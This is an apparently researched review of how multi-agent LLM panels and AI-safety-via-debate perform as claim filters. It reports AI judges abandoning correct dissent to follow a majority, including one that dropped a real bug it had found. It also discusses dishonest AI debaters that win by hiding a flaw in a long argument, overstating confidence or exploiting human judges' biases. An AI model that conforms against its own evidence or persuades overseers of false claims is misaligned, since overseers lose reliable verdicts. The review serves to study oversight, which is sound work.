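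Different models can't correct the errors in an outdated yearbook if it is the only document they have. Results for additional sources are more encouraging. For example, giving the two debaters in *Tool-MAD* different search tools raised accuracy on claims from Wikipedia by 11 points.

A second source of evidence also helps when agents don't debate. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) describes an agent that looks up claims in Wikidata, a database of structured facts. Adding web search raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) from 76.5% to 91.9% on FEVER and from 68.5% to 73.2% on AVeriTeC. FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, and a web search can often find the original article. The smaller gain on AVeriTeC, whose claims come from real fact-checks, is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

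More searching doesn't always help judges catch false claims. In MAD-Fact, the evaluators pool everything they find, so their evidence isn't independent. Ning and colleagues compared a version where GPT-4o agents search only when unsure with one where every agent must search before speaking. Across five datasets with 397 false claims, their published recalls imply that the system accepted about 28% of the false claims with optional search and 26% with mandatory search. Mandatory search lowered the rate on two datasets and raised it on three.

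A third version ended the discussion if the agents agreed in the first round, and required a search only if they disagreed. Ning and colleagues attribute its weaker results mainly to first-round agreements that were wrong. This rule saves searches, but it skips the required search when all the agents believe a false claim.

### Tools and executable checks

A tool can provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. If code adds up a column and gets a different total, every judge that accepted the wrong total has a reason to change its verdict. Few studies measure this effect separately. For example, the mathematical debate system that reached 92.5% precision had an agent that ran calculations, but the published ablation doesn't test the system without that agent.

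In a closer test, Zhang and colleagues asked a model to choose the best of its own ten attempts, first by only reading them, then with access to the source files and the ability to run code. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of office and programming tasks, so they measure the quality of whole answers rather than the precision of claims.

| Method of choosing | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
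|---|---|---|
| No choice (average attempt) | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Judge reads the attempts | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Judge also has files and code | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |

Files and code added 2.1 points for Gemini and 1.0 for Claude. With the same tools, VeriHarness added about two more points by checking disputed and agreed claims separately and giving the model written procedures for finding typical errors. The model therefore needed guidance on which claims to test and how, in addition to the tools.

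Running code can give false reassurance. If every attempt uses the draft report instead of the final one, recalculating the total from the draft will reproduce the same wrong figure. When Zhang and colleagues let the model improve its own checking procedures based on past failures, it produced, in two separate experiments, the rule that a recalculation matching the existing answers doesn't confirm them.

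## What happens to error correction once judges see each other's votes?

Running code or looking up a record can expose a mistake that every judge on a panel shares. This helps only if the result can change the panel's verdict, and Shu found that one round of debate can stop it from having any effect. That finding comes from a single-author preprint about computer code.

### Seven judges and 600 programs

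Shu collected 600 programs that seven models had written for two standard sets of Python tasks. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its task, so the results concern whether an answer is true rather than whether a text supports it. Seven other models, each from a different provider, judged every program.

In the blind round, no judge saw another's verdict. In each of three debate rounds, the judges saw the other six verdicts, without names and with up to 400 characters of reasoning each, and ruled again. Shu followed the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round:

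| Round | Unanimous verdicts | One-vote majorities | Verdicts changed since the last round | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | – | 24 |
| Debate 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 22 |
| Debate 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 22 |
| Debate 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 22 |

Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, because the debate corrected two wrong majorities and overturned no correct ones. But dissent disappeared. In the blind round, 16 of the 24 wrong majorities had at least one dissenter, while by the third debate round the 22 wrong majorities that remained were all unanimous. In one case, a judge that had found a real bug changed its vote, explaining that most reviewers had called the program correct.

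In these 291 programs, 16 of the 24 wrong verdicts had dissenters, but so did most of the correct ones, so dissent alone was a weak sign of error. The majority was wrong on 16 of 176 split votes (9.1%) and 8 of 115 unanimous ones (7.0%). A one-vote margin was a clearer sign of error. Across all 600 programs, the blind majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 one-vote splits and 85.5% of the other programs.

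### What one replaced vote can change

The simplest way to add an outside check is to let its result replace one judge's vote. Shu proves that on a panel with an odd number of judges, this can change the verdict only when the majority is a single vote.

Let *k* be the number of judges and *s* the number who vote to accept. The panel accepts if *s* is at least (k + 1) ÷ 2 and rejects if *s* is at most (k − 1) ÷ 2. Replacing one vote changes *s* by at most 1, so it can change the decision only if *s* already equals one of those two numbers, which means the majority is a single vote.

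Suppose seven judges accept a program by 4 to 3, but a test shows that it is faulty. If the test replaces a judge who voted in favour, the panel rejects the program by 4 to 3, but replacing a judge who voted against changes nothing. If the original vote was 5 to 2, replacing one judge with the test can only narrow it to 4 to 3, so the panel still accepts the faulty program, even if the test is infallible.

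Shu ran a fixed fifth of the tests on each program and counted the result, pass or fail, as a vote. Substituting this vote for each of the seven judges' votes in turn gave 291 × 7 = 2,037 trials per round. In the blind round, 8 trials changed the panel's decision, and all 8 were corrections. They came from two programs with 4–3 splits, where replacing any of the four majority votes reversed the decision. In the other eight 4–3 splits, the tests agreed with the majority. After each debate round, the substitutions changed no decisions.

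The loss was therefore two corrections among 291 programs. Shu also tried a stronger rule, an override that lets the tests overrule the whole panel. An override limited to one-vote splits corrected the same share of programs before the debate and never changed a verdict afterwards. An unrestricted override made the panel slightly worse after the debate, and its published precision and net effect imply one correct reversal and two wrong ones.

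If that override always replaced the panel's verdict with the test result when the two differed, the test results must have matched the other 21 wrong verdicts. If correct programs pass every test, none could have failed a fifth of them, so in those 21 cases the panel and the tests had both accepted a faulty program. Running more tests might have caught these false acceptances, but running the same tests earlier would not have.

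### Did the judges persuade one another?

To find out what made the judges converge, Shu repeated the first debate round with parts removed. The comparison covers the 280 programs that had readable verdicts in every version. The unanimity figures in the last two rows are calculated from the published differences.

| What the judges received before ruling again | Unanimous verdicts | Share of the full debate's increase |
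|---|---|---|
| Blind round, for comparison | 43.2% | – |
| A request to take a second careful look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| The real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| The real verdicts with reasons (full debate) | 93.9% | 100% |

Adding reasons to the real verdicts raised unanimity by 4.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 8.1. This small increase may not come from persuasion, since the version with reasons was also longer.

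The second look reproduced most of the increase in agreement without any contact between judges. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, since judges that fix their own careless errors will also agree more often, because the majority is usually right. For the same reason, it proves little that 96.3% of the changed verdicts in the real debate moved towards the majority of the other judges.

With random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes followed the majority, but this doesn't clearly show whether judges follow their peers blindly or become more lenient on a second reading. Shu gave each random verdict a 0.82 probability of being "correct", so when six such verdicts aren't tied, the majority verdict is "correct" about 99% of the time. Random verdicts split evenly between "correct" and "incorrect" would have been a better test.

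### The close votes that disappeared

Shu dropped a program as soon as the software couldn't read one judge's verdict, which left 323 of the 600 programs after the first debate round. In the blind round, the judges had split by one vote on 31.1% of the 277 dropped programs, compared with 3.7% of the remaining ones. The blind majority had been right on 70.8% of the dropped programs and 92.0% of the remaining ones.

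Shu makes a fair comparison by using the same programs throughout. Comparing the 25.0% unanimity of all 600 programs with the 93.8% of the survivors would have overstated the effect of debate by about 13 points. However, the percentages imply that about 86 of the 98 one-vote splits left the study before the effect of debate on them could be measured. The finding that replacing a vote has no effect after debate therefore rests on the few close votes that remained.

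One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, had an unreadable verdict in 256 of the 277 cases. Without it, the panel's unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. But this smaller panel had only 298 usable programs, seven more than before, so other judges must have failed on many of the same programs. A 400-token limit may have cut some responses short.

Shu repeated the main comparison on the MATH-500 competition problems. One debate round on 141 answers raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts from one to seven.

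### Does this happen on other panels?

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, also compared debate with reconsidering alone, and found that seeing peers mattered much more. They ran three copies of each of three small open models on questions with known answers. The share of questions on which the agents were unanimously wrong was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher when they debated than when they reconsidered alone for as many rounds. Debate was more accurate than a vote on the initial answers by only about one percentage point with two of the models, and the gain with the third could be due to chance.

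The gap widened in debates of twelve rounds. Among groups that disagreed at first, 94% to 99% became unanimous after debate, compared with about 36% after reconsidering alone. The three debating agents then had 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that hadn't talked. Kohli had found similarly few effective votes before any exchange, so debate can shrink a number that is already small. The models, questions and instructions differ from Shu's, and Shu's 79.6% shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

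The wording of the follow-up prompt also affects how often a model changes its answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o science questions it had already answered. It changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

In the main experiment, five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 exam questions. A majority vote on their first answers was right on 76.2% of the questions. When the agents disagreed, one version of the experiment had them reconsider alone, and another had them read one another's reasoning. Both versions raised the vote's accuracy to 77.35%. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading one another's reasoning corrected the vote on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens.

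Following a peer can correct an error as well as introduce one. Hao and colleagues examined 960 cases in which an agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the others' choices. Of these switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Instructions that encouraged independence reduced both helpful and harmful switches, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

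The danger is greatest when every judge sees the same false verdict. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six older open models whether content was unsafe. They then asked again after showing each model a message from six invented peers. The figures are false alarms, meaning the share of harmless items that the models called unsafe:

| What the models saw | Average model | Majority of six |
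|---|---|---|
| No message | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who give the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% |

Voting cancelled some errors in the first two rows but increased them in the third, because once most judges are wrong about most items, a majority is wrong about nearly all of them. The third row is a deliberately extreme case, since real peers are rarely all wrong together. It also concerns safety labels, where the models followed peers much more often towards "unsafe" (75.3%) than towards "safe" (16.8%). The share of harmful items that the panel missed rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%, but a filter that drops flagged items would lose true claims when judges followed their peers in flagging them.

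Models seem much less likely to change their answers on questions of opinion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), recent models debated 50 political and social questions, and their final choices matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. This is closer to Shu's result than it looks, because Shu's judges also kept about 88% of their verdicts in the first debate round, but many panels were only one or two changes away from unanimity.

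Qian also found that models expressed strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when instructed to be friendly, and in 9.5% to 19.3% when instructed to be hostile. A filter should therefore ask each judge for a verdict on the claim and ignore how strongly it expresses agreement with the others.

### Overturning a majority after the debate

A majority can be overridden even when the vote isn't close, but this requires some way of knowing which majorities are wrong. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of finding them on 1,754 exam questions. The task was to choose one answer rather than filter claims. Three models from different companies answered independently and then debated for two rounds. They still split two to one on 686 questions, so debate doesn't always erase disagreement. One agent's assigned role was to resist conformity, which may have helped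 preserve the disagreement.

The lone dissenter was right in 175 of those 686 splits, so siding with the minority every time would have lowered accuracy sharply. He and colleagues first let GPT-4o read the whole debate and decide whether to overturn the majority. It overturned 164 answers, 70 correctly and 94 wrongly. Its flip precision, the share of reversals that were correct, was 42.7%, and overall accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

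They then trained a small statistical classifier on 22 features of each debate, such as how often the agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the dissenter had held the same position throughout. The classifier overturned a majority only when its estimated probability that the minority was right passed a high threshold. It made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, a flip precision of 81.2%, and raised accuracy by 1.71 points.

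The odds formula used earlier for filters explains why the first method failed. The odds that a dissenter was right were 175 to 511, or 0.34. To break even, an override has to raise those odds to 1, which takes a multiplier of about 2.9. GPT-4o overturned 40% of the majorities it should have overturned and 18.4% of those it shouldn't have, so its multiplier was only 2.2. This was better than chance, but not enough given how rarely the minority is right. The classifier's corresponding rates were 22.3% and 1.8%, which give a multiplier of nearly 13.

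Some of the classifier's advantage may come from overfitting, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of six question sets using the same predictions they report results on. With one threshold for all six, also chosen afterwards, the gain was 1.08 points. GPT-4o had no adjustable threshold, and a more cautious version might have done better. Eight of the classifier's features came from GPT-4o's own assessment of the debate, but without them the gain was still 1.43 points.

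Even a perfect version could have acted only on two-to-one splits, so it would have left about 275 wrong answers uncorrected. Those answers need a check that doesn't depend on the votes.

### Putting the check before the debate

A test gives the same result whether it runs before or after a debate, but its timing matters when the result counts as just one vote or when the system uses disagreement to decide which claims to test. Using disagreement this way is common because outside checks, such as web searches and human reviews, are often too expensive to run on every claim.

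In Shu's blind round, the panel was wrong on about 107 of the 600 programs. Checking only the 98 programs decided by one vote, a sixth of the total, would have covered about 34 of those errors, or a third. The other 73 errors had larger majorities, so the system should also check a random sample of the claims on which the judges agree.

These findings suggest the following order:

1. Each judge rules without seeing the others, and the system stores the votes.
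2. The system runs its outside check, on every claim if the check is cheap and otherwise on the closest votes and a random sample of the rest.
3. If the check clearly refutes or confirms a claim, that decides the matter, whatever the votes.
4. The judges debate only the claims that remain open, with the results of the check in front of them.
5. The acceptance rule uses the stored blind votes as well as the final ones, and doesn't treat agreement after the debate as extra evidence.

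Nobody has tested this whole sequence. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They studied 3,211 failed debates and found that individual mistakes often became group mistakes when the agents first saw one another's answers. Across their experiments, agents in a correct minority failed to change the final answer in 13.5% of cases and succeeded in 5.8%. Discussion also corrected a wrong initial majority in 20.7% of debates, and it turned a correct majority into a wrong answer in only 3.6%.

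Later stages can add a lot if they work from independent verdicts. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), three copies of an open model listed the faulty steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems without seeing each other's lists. A later stage then checked and merged the lists or let the judges argue about them. The combined system beat Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone, by up to 12 points on a measure that balances catching faulty steps against clearing sound ones. Each judge had to quote the specific steps it faulted, so the later stage could check more than the number of votes. The debaters in *VeRA* saw the vote tally in every round and still filtered well, perhaps because each had to run a new check before ruling again.

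How reliable an override must be depends on whether it removes or restores a claim. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as losing a true one. Removing claims the panel accepted is then worthwhile if more than one in ten of them is false, but restoring claims the panel rejected is worthwhile only if more than nine in ten of them are true. An arbiter with a precision of 42.7% could therefore be useful for removing claims, while a classifier with 81.2% would not be good enough for restoring them. He and colleagues measured precision on a choice between two answers, so a filter's precision would need to be measured separately for removals and restorations.

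## Can a persuasive argument make the judge accept a false claim?

Irving and colleagues assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. When this assumption fails, a debater can win with a false claim, and the filter keeps it. The judge may be unable to check the decisive step, prefer an argument for its style, or mistake confidence for knowledge. Some AI judges also accept a critic's statements without checking them, as happened on the programming tasks.

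### A flaw that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob could always tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Real debaters often have trouble locating an error, as Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update*. They ran debates with human debaters and judges, including many about physics problems, and encountered the obfuscated-arguments problem: a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both sides knew the conclusion was wrong.

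For example, a quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime, because it has no factors below a certain value and none above it. Bob knows from the test that one of these statements is false, but to say which, he would have to find a factor, which can be impractical even for the fastest computers. Each time the debate moves to one part of the range, Alice can split that part again. The small range that the judge finally checks will almost certainly contain no factor, so Alice will seem to be right.

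Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find. In their physics arguments, nothing similar gave the trick away. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

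Spot checks don't reliably catch a false step in a long argument. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it. The judge could reject every long argument that might hide a flaw, but would then also reject many true claims.

### Estimating the flaw instead of finding it

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to locate the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns a probability to each one and to the various combinations. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until the question is small enough for a person to answer.

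In the last round, the payoff is:

Alice's reward = direction × (truth − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Truth is 1 if the person finds the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. The formula for earlier rounds is similar, but it compares Bob's probability with the probability implied by his next set of estimates.

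Suppose Alice's claim is true only if ten subclaims are all true, and both debaters know that exactly one subclaim is false but not which. Bob can say that the whole claim is false while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

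Bob could abuse this freedom by doubting true claims too. The protocol therefore increases the stakes each round, so that an honest Alice can win back more than she has lost once Bob, or the person at the end, gives an accurate answer. This works only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

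A chain of ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can make it certain that some step fails. A claim that most studies support a drug is more stable. If 40 of 60 studies support the drug, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly, and that the final human ruling is right. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. A filter built this way would lose recall to protect precision.

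The protection could also require a lot of computation. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of three, this is 1/256, and Bob's estimates must be accurate enough to keep a dishonest Alice's average reward well below that. The proof's bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for *q* subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each round can have only a few subclaims.

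The paper offers a proof and no experiment. Its first version defined stability incorrectly, which the authors corrected in a later revision.

### Style and the human judge

The assumption that the human judge rules correctly may be the hardest to satisfy outside mathematics. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with four detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had the full story and had to keep to its facts. The 369 participants each read one debate, but not the story, and decided who was guilty.

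In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers altered one side's arguments to appeal to one of four biases. They measured how far this moved verdicts towards the altered side, in percentage points:

| Bias | Tendency | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Preferring the longer argument | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Holding on to the first information received | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
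| Pro-jargon | Taking technical language for expertise | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacy oversight | Missing faulty logic | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

A side that would otherwise convince half the judges would convince about 59%. Only the combined effect of the biases is statistically reliable, and which bias matters most can't be determined from the data.

The shift favored whichever side had the altered arguments, including the side accusing the real culprit. The judge would therefore accept more false claims only when the false side uses these techniques more, or better, than the true side. Two debaters trained to win might both learn the techniques, and the effects might cancel out, but the study did not test this because it altered only one side at a time.

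The 8.6-point effect is probably larger than an average attempt would produce, because the researchers kept an altered debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way. But a debater trained against human judges might find more effective techniques.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder.

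Liu and colleagues tested no remedies. Participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. That may mean noticing a bias protects against it. However, participants identified the altered side after giving their verdicts, so some may have labeled a side as altered because they had already rejected it.

Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, though this too is only a correlation. The researchers suggest asking judges to assess evidence, logic and replies separately before they rule, an idea borrowed from courts and debating competitions.

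### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who may already believe something false. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerns US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement is that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it supported exploratory research. People who think supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false one.

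About half the participants held the true general belief about their topic and half held the false one. They chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy, where the judge could question a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy.

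Debate raised the judges' accuracy by 16.3 points, a statistically significant gain, but their accuracy began below chance. Replacing their first answers with coin tosses would have produced more than half of that gain by raising accuracy to 50% on average. The 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%. Debate's final 8.9-point lead over consultancy could also be luck. Debate corrected more judges than it misled, but after it they still accepted the false statement 42% of the time.

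AI judges read the same debates, with these results when they had no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically reliable. Gemma, a small open model, accepted 28% of the false statements before the debate and 53% after it. The other five models were still far more accurate than the human judges. Their training data probably included many of these facts, so a debate could add little and could still lead them to abandon a correct answer. Consultancy similarly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

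Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Among judges with a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. The difference between the models may therefore reflect how each balanced these instructions rather than how easily arguments persuade it.

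### How much is confidence worth?

A debater can gain an unfair advantage by overstating their confidence. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim with a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100.

Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability the debater gave to the outcome, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In base 2, the honest debater loses about 0.14 points per claim on average and the dishonest one about 0.27. Honesty is then the better strategy, provided that the debaters aim for the best average score and someone can establish the outcome.

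A filter can also use the judge's confidence. Carro and colleagues pooled human verdicts from several of their debate conditions and found that 61.3% of the verdicts were correct. Keeping only verdicts with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts.

Out of 100 verdicts, the stricter threshold keeps about 21 correct and 7 wrong ones, and drops about 41 correct ones. Meeting the threshold multiplies the odds that a verdict is correct by roughly 1.9, so confidence is somewhat informative, but a quarter of the most confident verdicts are still wrong. Combining judges also seemed to help. When the researchers grouped the human verdicts and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

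### COVID-19 claims and hidden passages

Debate also helped in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), a study of claims about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. They judged whether claims were true or false in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and could question the AI advisers over three rounds. The advisers all ran on GPT-4o and received reference sources to cite.

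Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptical judges, final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, though this difference could be due to chance.

In the consultancies, no one opposed the consultant's argument. The judge began with the correct answer in 140 sessions where the consultant argued against it, and accepted the false answer in about half of them. Consultants who argued for the truth corrected the judge in 75% of the 83 sessions where the judge began with a wrong answer.

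Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic, though not by much in absolute terms. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy, where they heard only one adviser's arguments, they scored 0.335, which is worse than always saying 50%.

An earlier study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), found a larger benefit when the judge couldn't see the evidence. The questions were about short science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. With human debaters, many of them from a university debating team, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

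When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the figures were 78% and 80%, with no detectable difference. GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers at the time. Judges chose the wrong answer in only 13% of the consultancies where GPT-4 argued for it, compared with 40% for human consultants. GPT-4 was also a weak critic because it quoted much less of the story and often repeated itself.

Michael and colleagues examined the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. The researchers blamed rhetoric and style in only 8%, although judges may not notice when style has influenced them. Even verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were wrong 12% of the time.

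### Why do the results differ?

| Study with human judges | What judges had to go on | Before debate | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Arguments and genuine quotations | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | The same, with fewer quotations | About 50% | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments citing supplied sources | 63.2% | 70.1% | 60.0% |
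| Carro and colleagues | Short arguments | 41.3% | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Access to evidence is the most plausible explanation. The judges of the science fiction stories had no prior opinion, and a single genuine quotation could settle a question, so they didn't have to trust either debater about what the text said. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges had two short, conflicting accounts and no independent way to check them. The detective debates fall in between, because the facts were accurate but each side chose and interpreted them. Judges in those debates were right only about half the time overall.

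Practice may also matter. Michael and colleagues had 19 people judge debates repeatedly and told them the correct answer after each one. With human debaters, the better half of these judges were right at least 90% of the time. Carro and colleagues' participants each judged a single debate, as did the people who read the detective stories.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the gap between an AI judge and the debaters has to be the right size. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too similar to the debaters to gain from them, while the small open models may be too weak to assess their arguments. They call this explanation tentative because they didn't isolate the gap from other differences between the models.

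The studies also compare debate with different baselines. Consultancy is easy to beat because the only adviser argues for the wrong answer about half the time. A filter's designer would want to know whether debate beats a judge who reads the same sources alone, and none of these studies tested that with human judges. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without altered arguments, so their study can show that judges are vulnerable but not that debate is worse than the alternatives. Debate can correct more mistakes than it causes even if judges base some verdicts on style.
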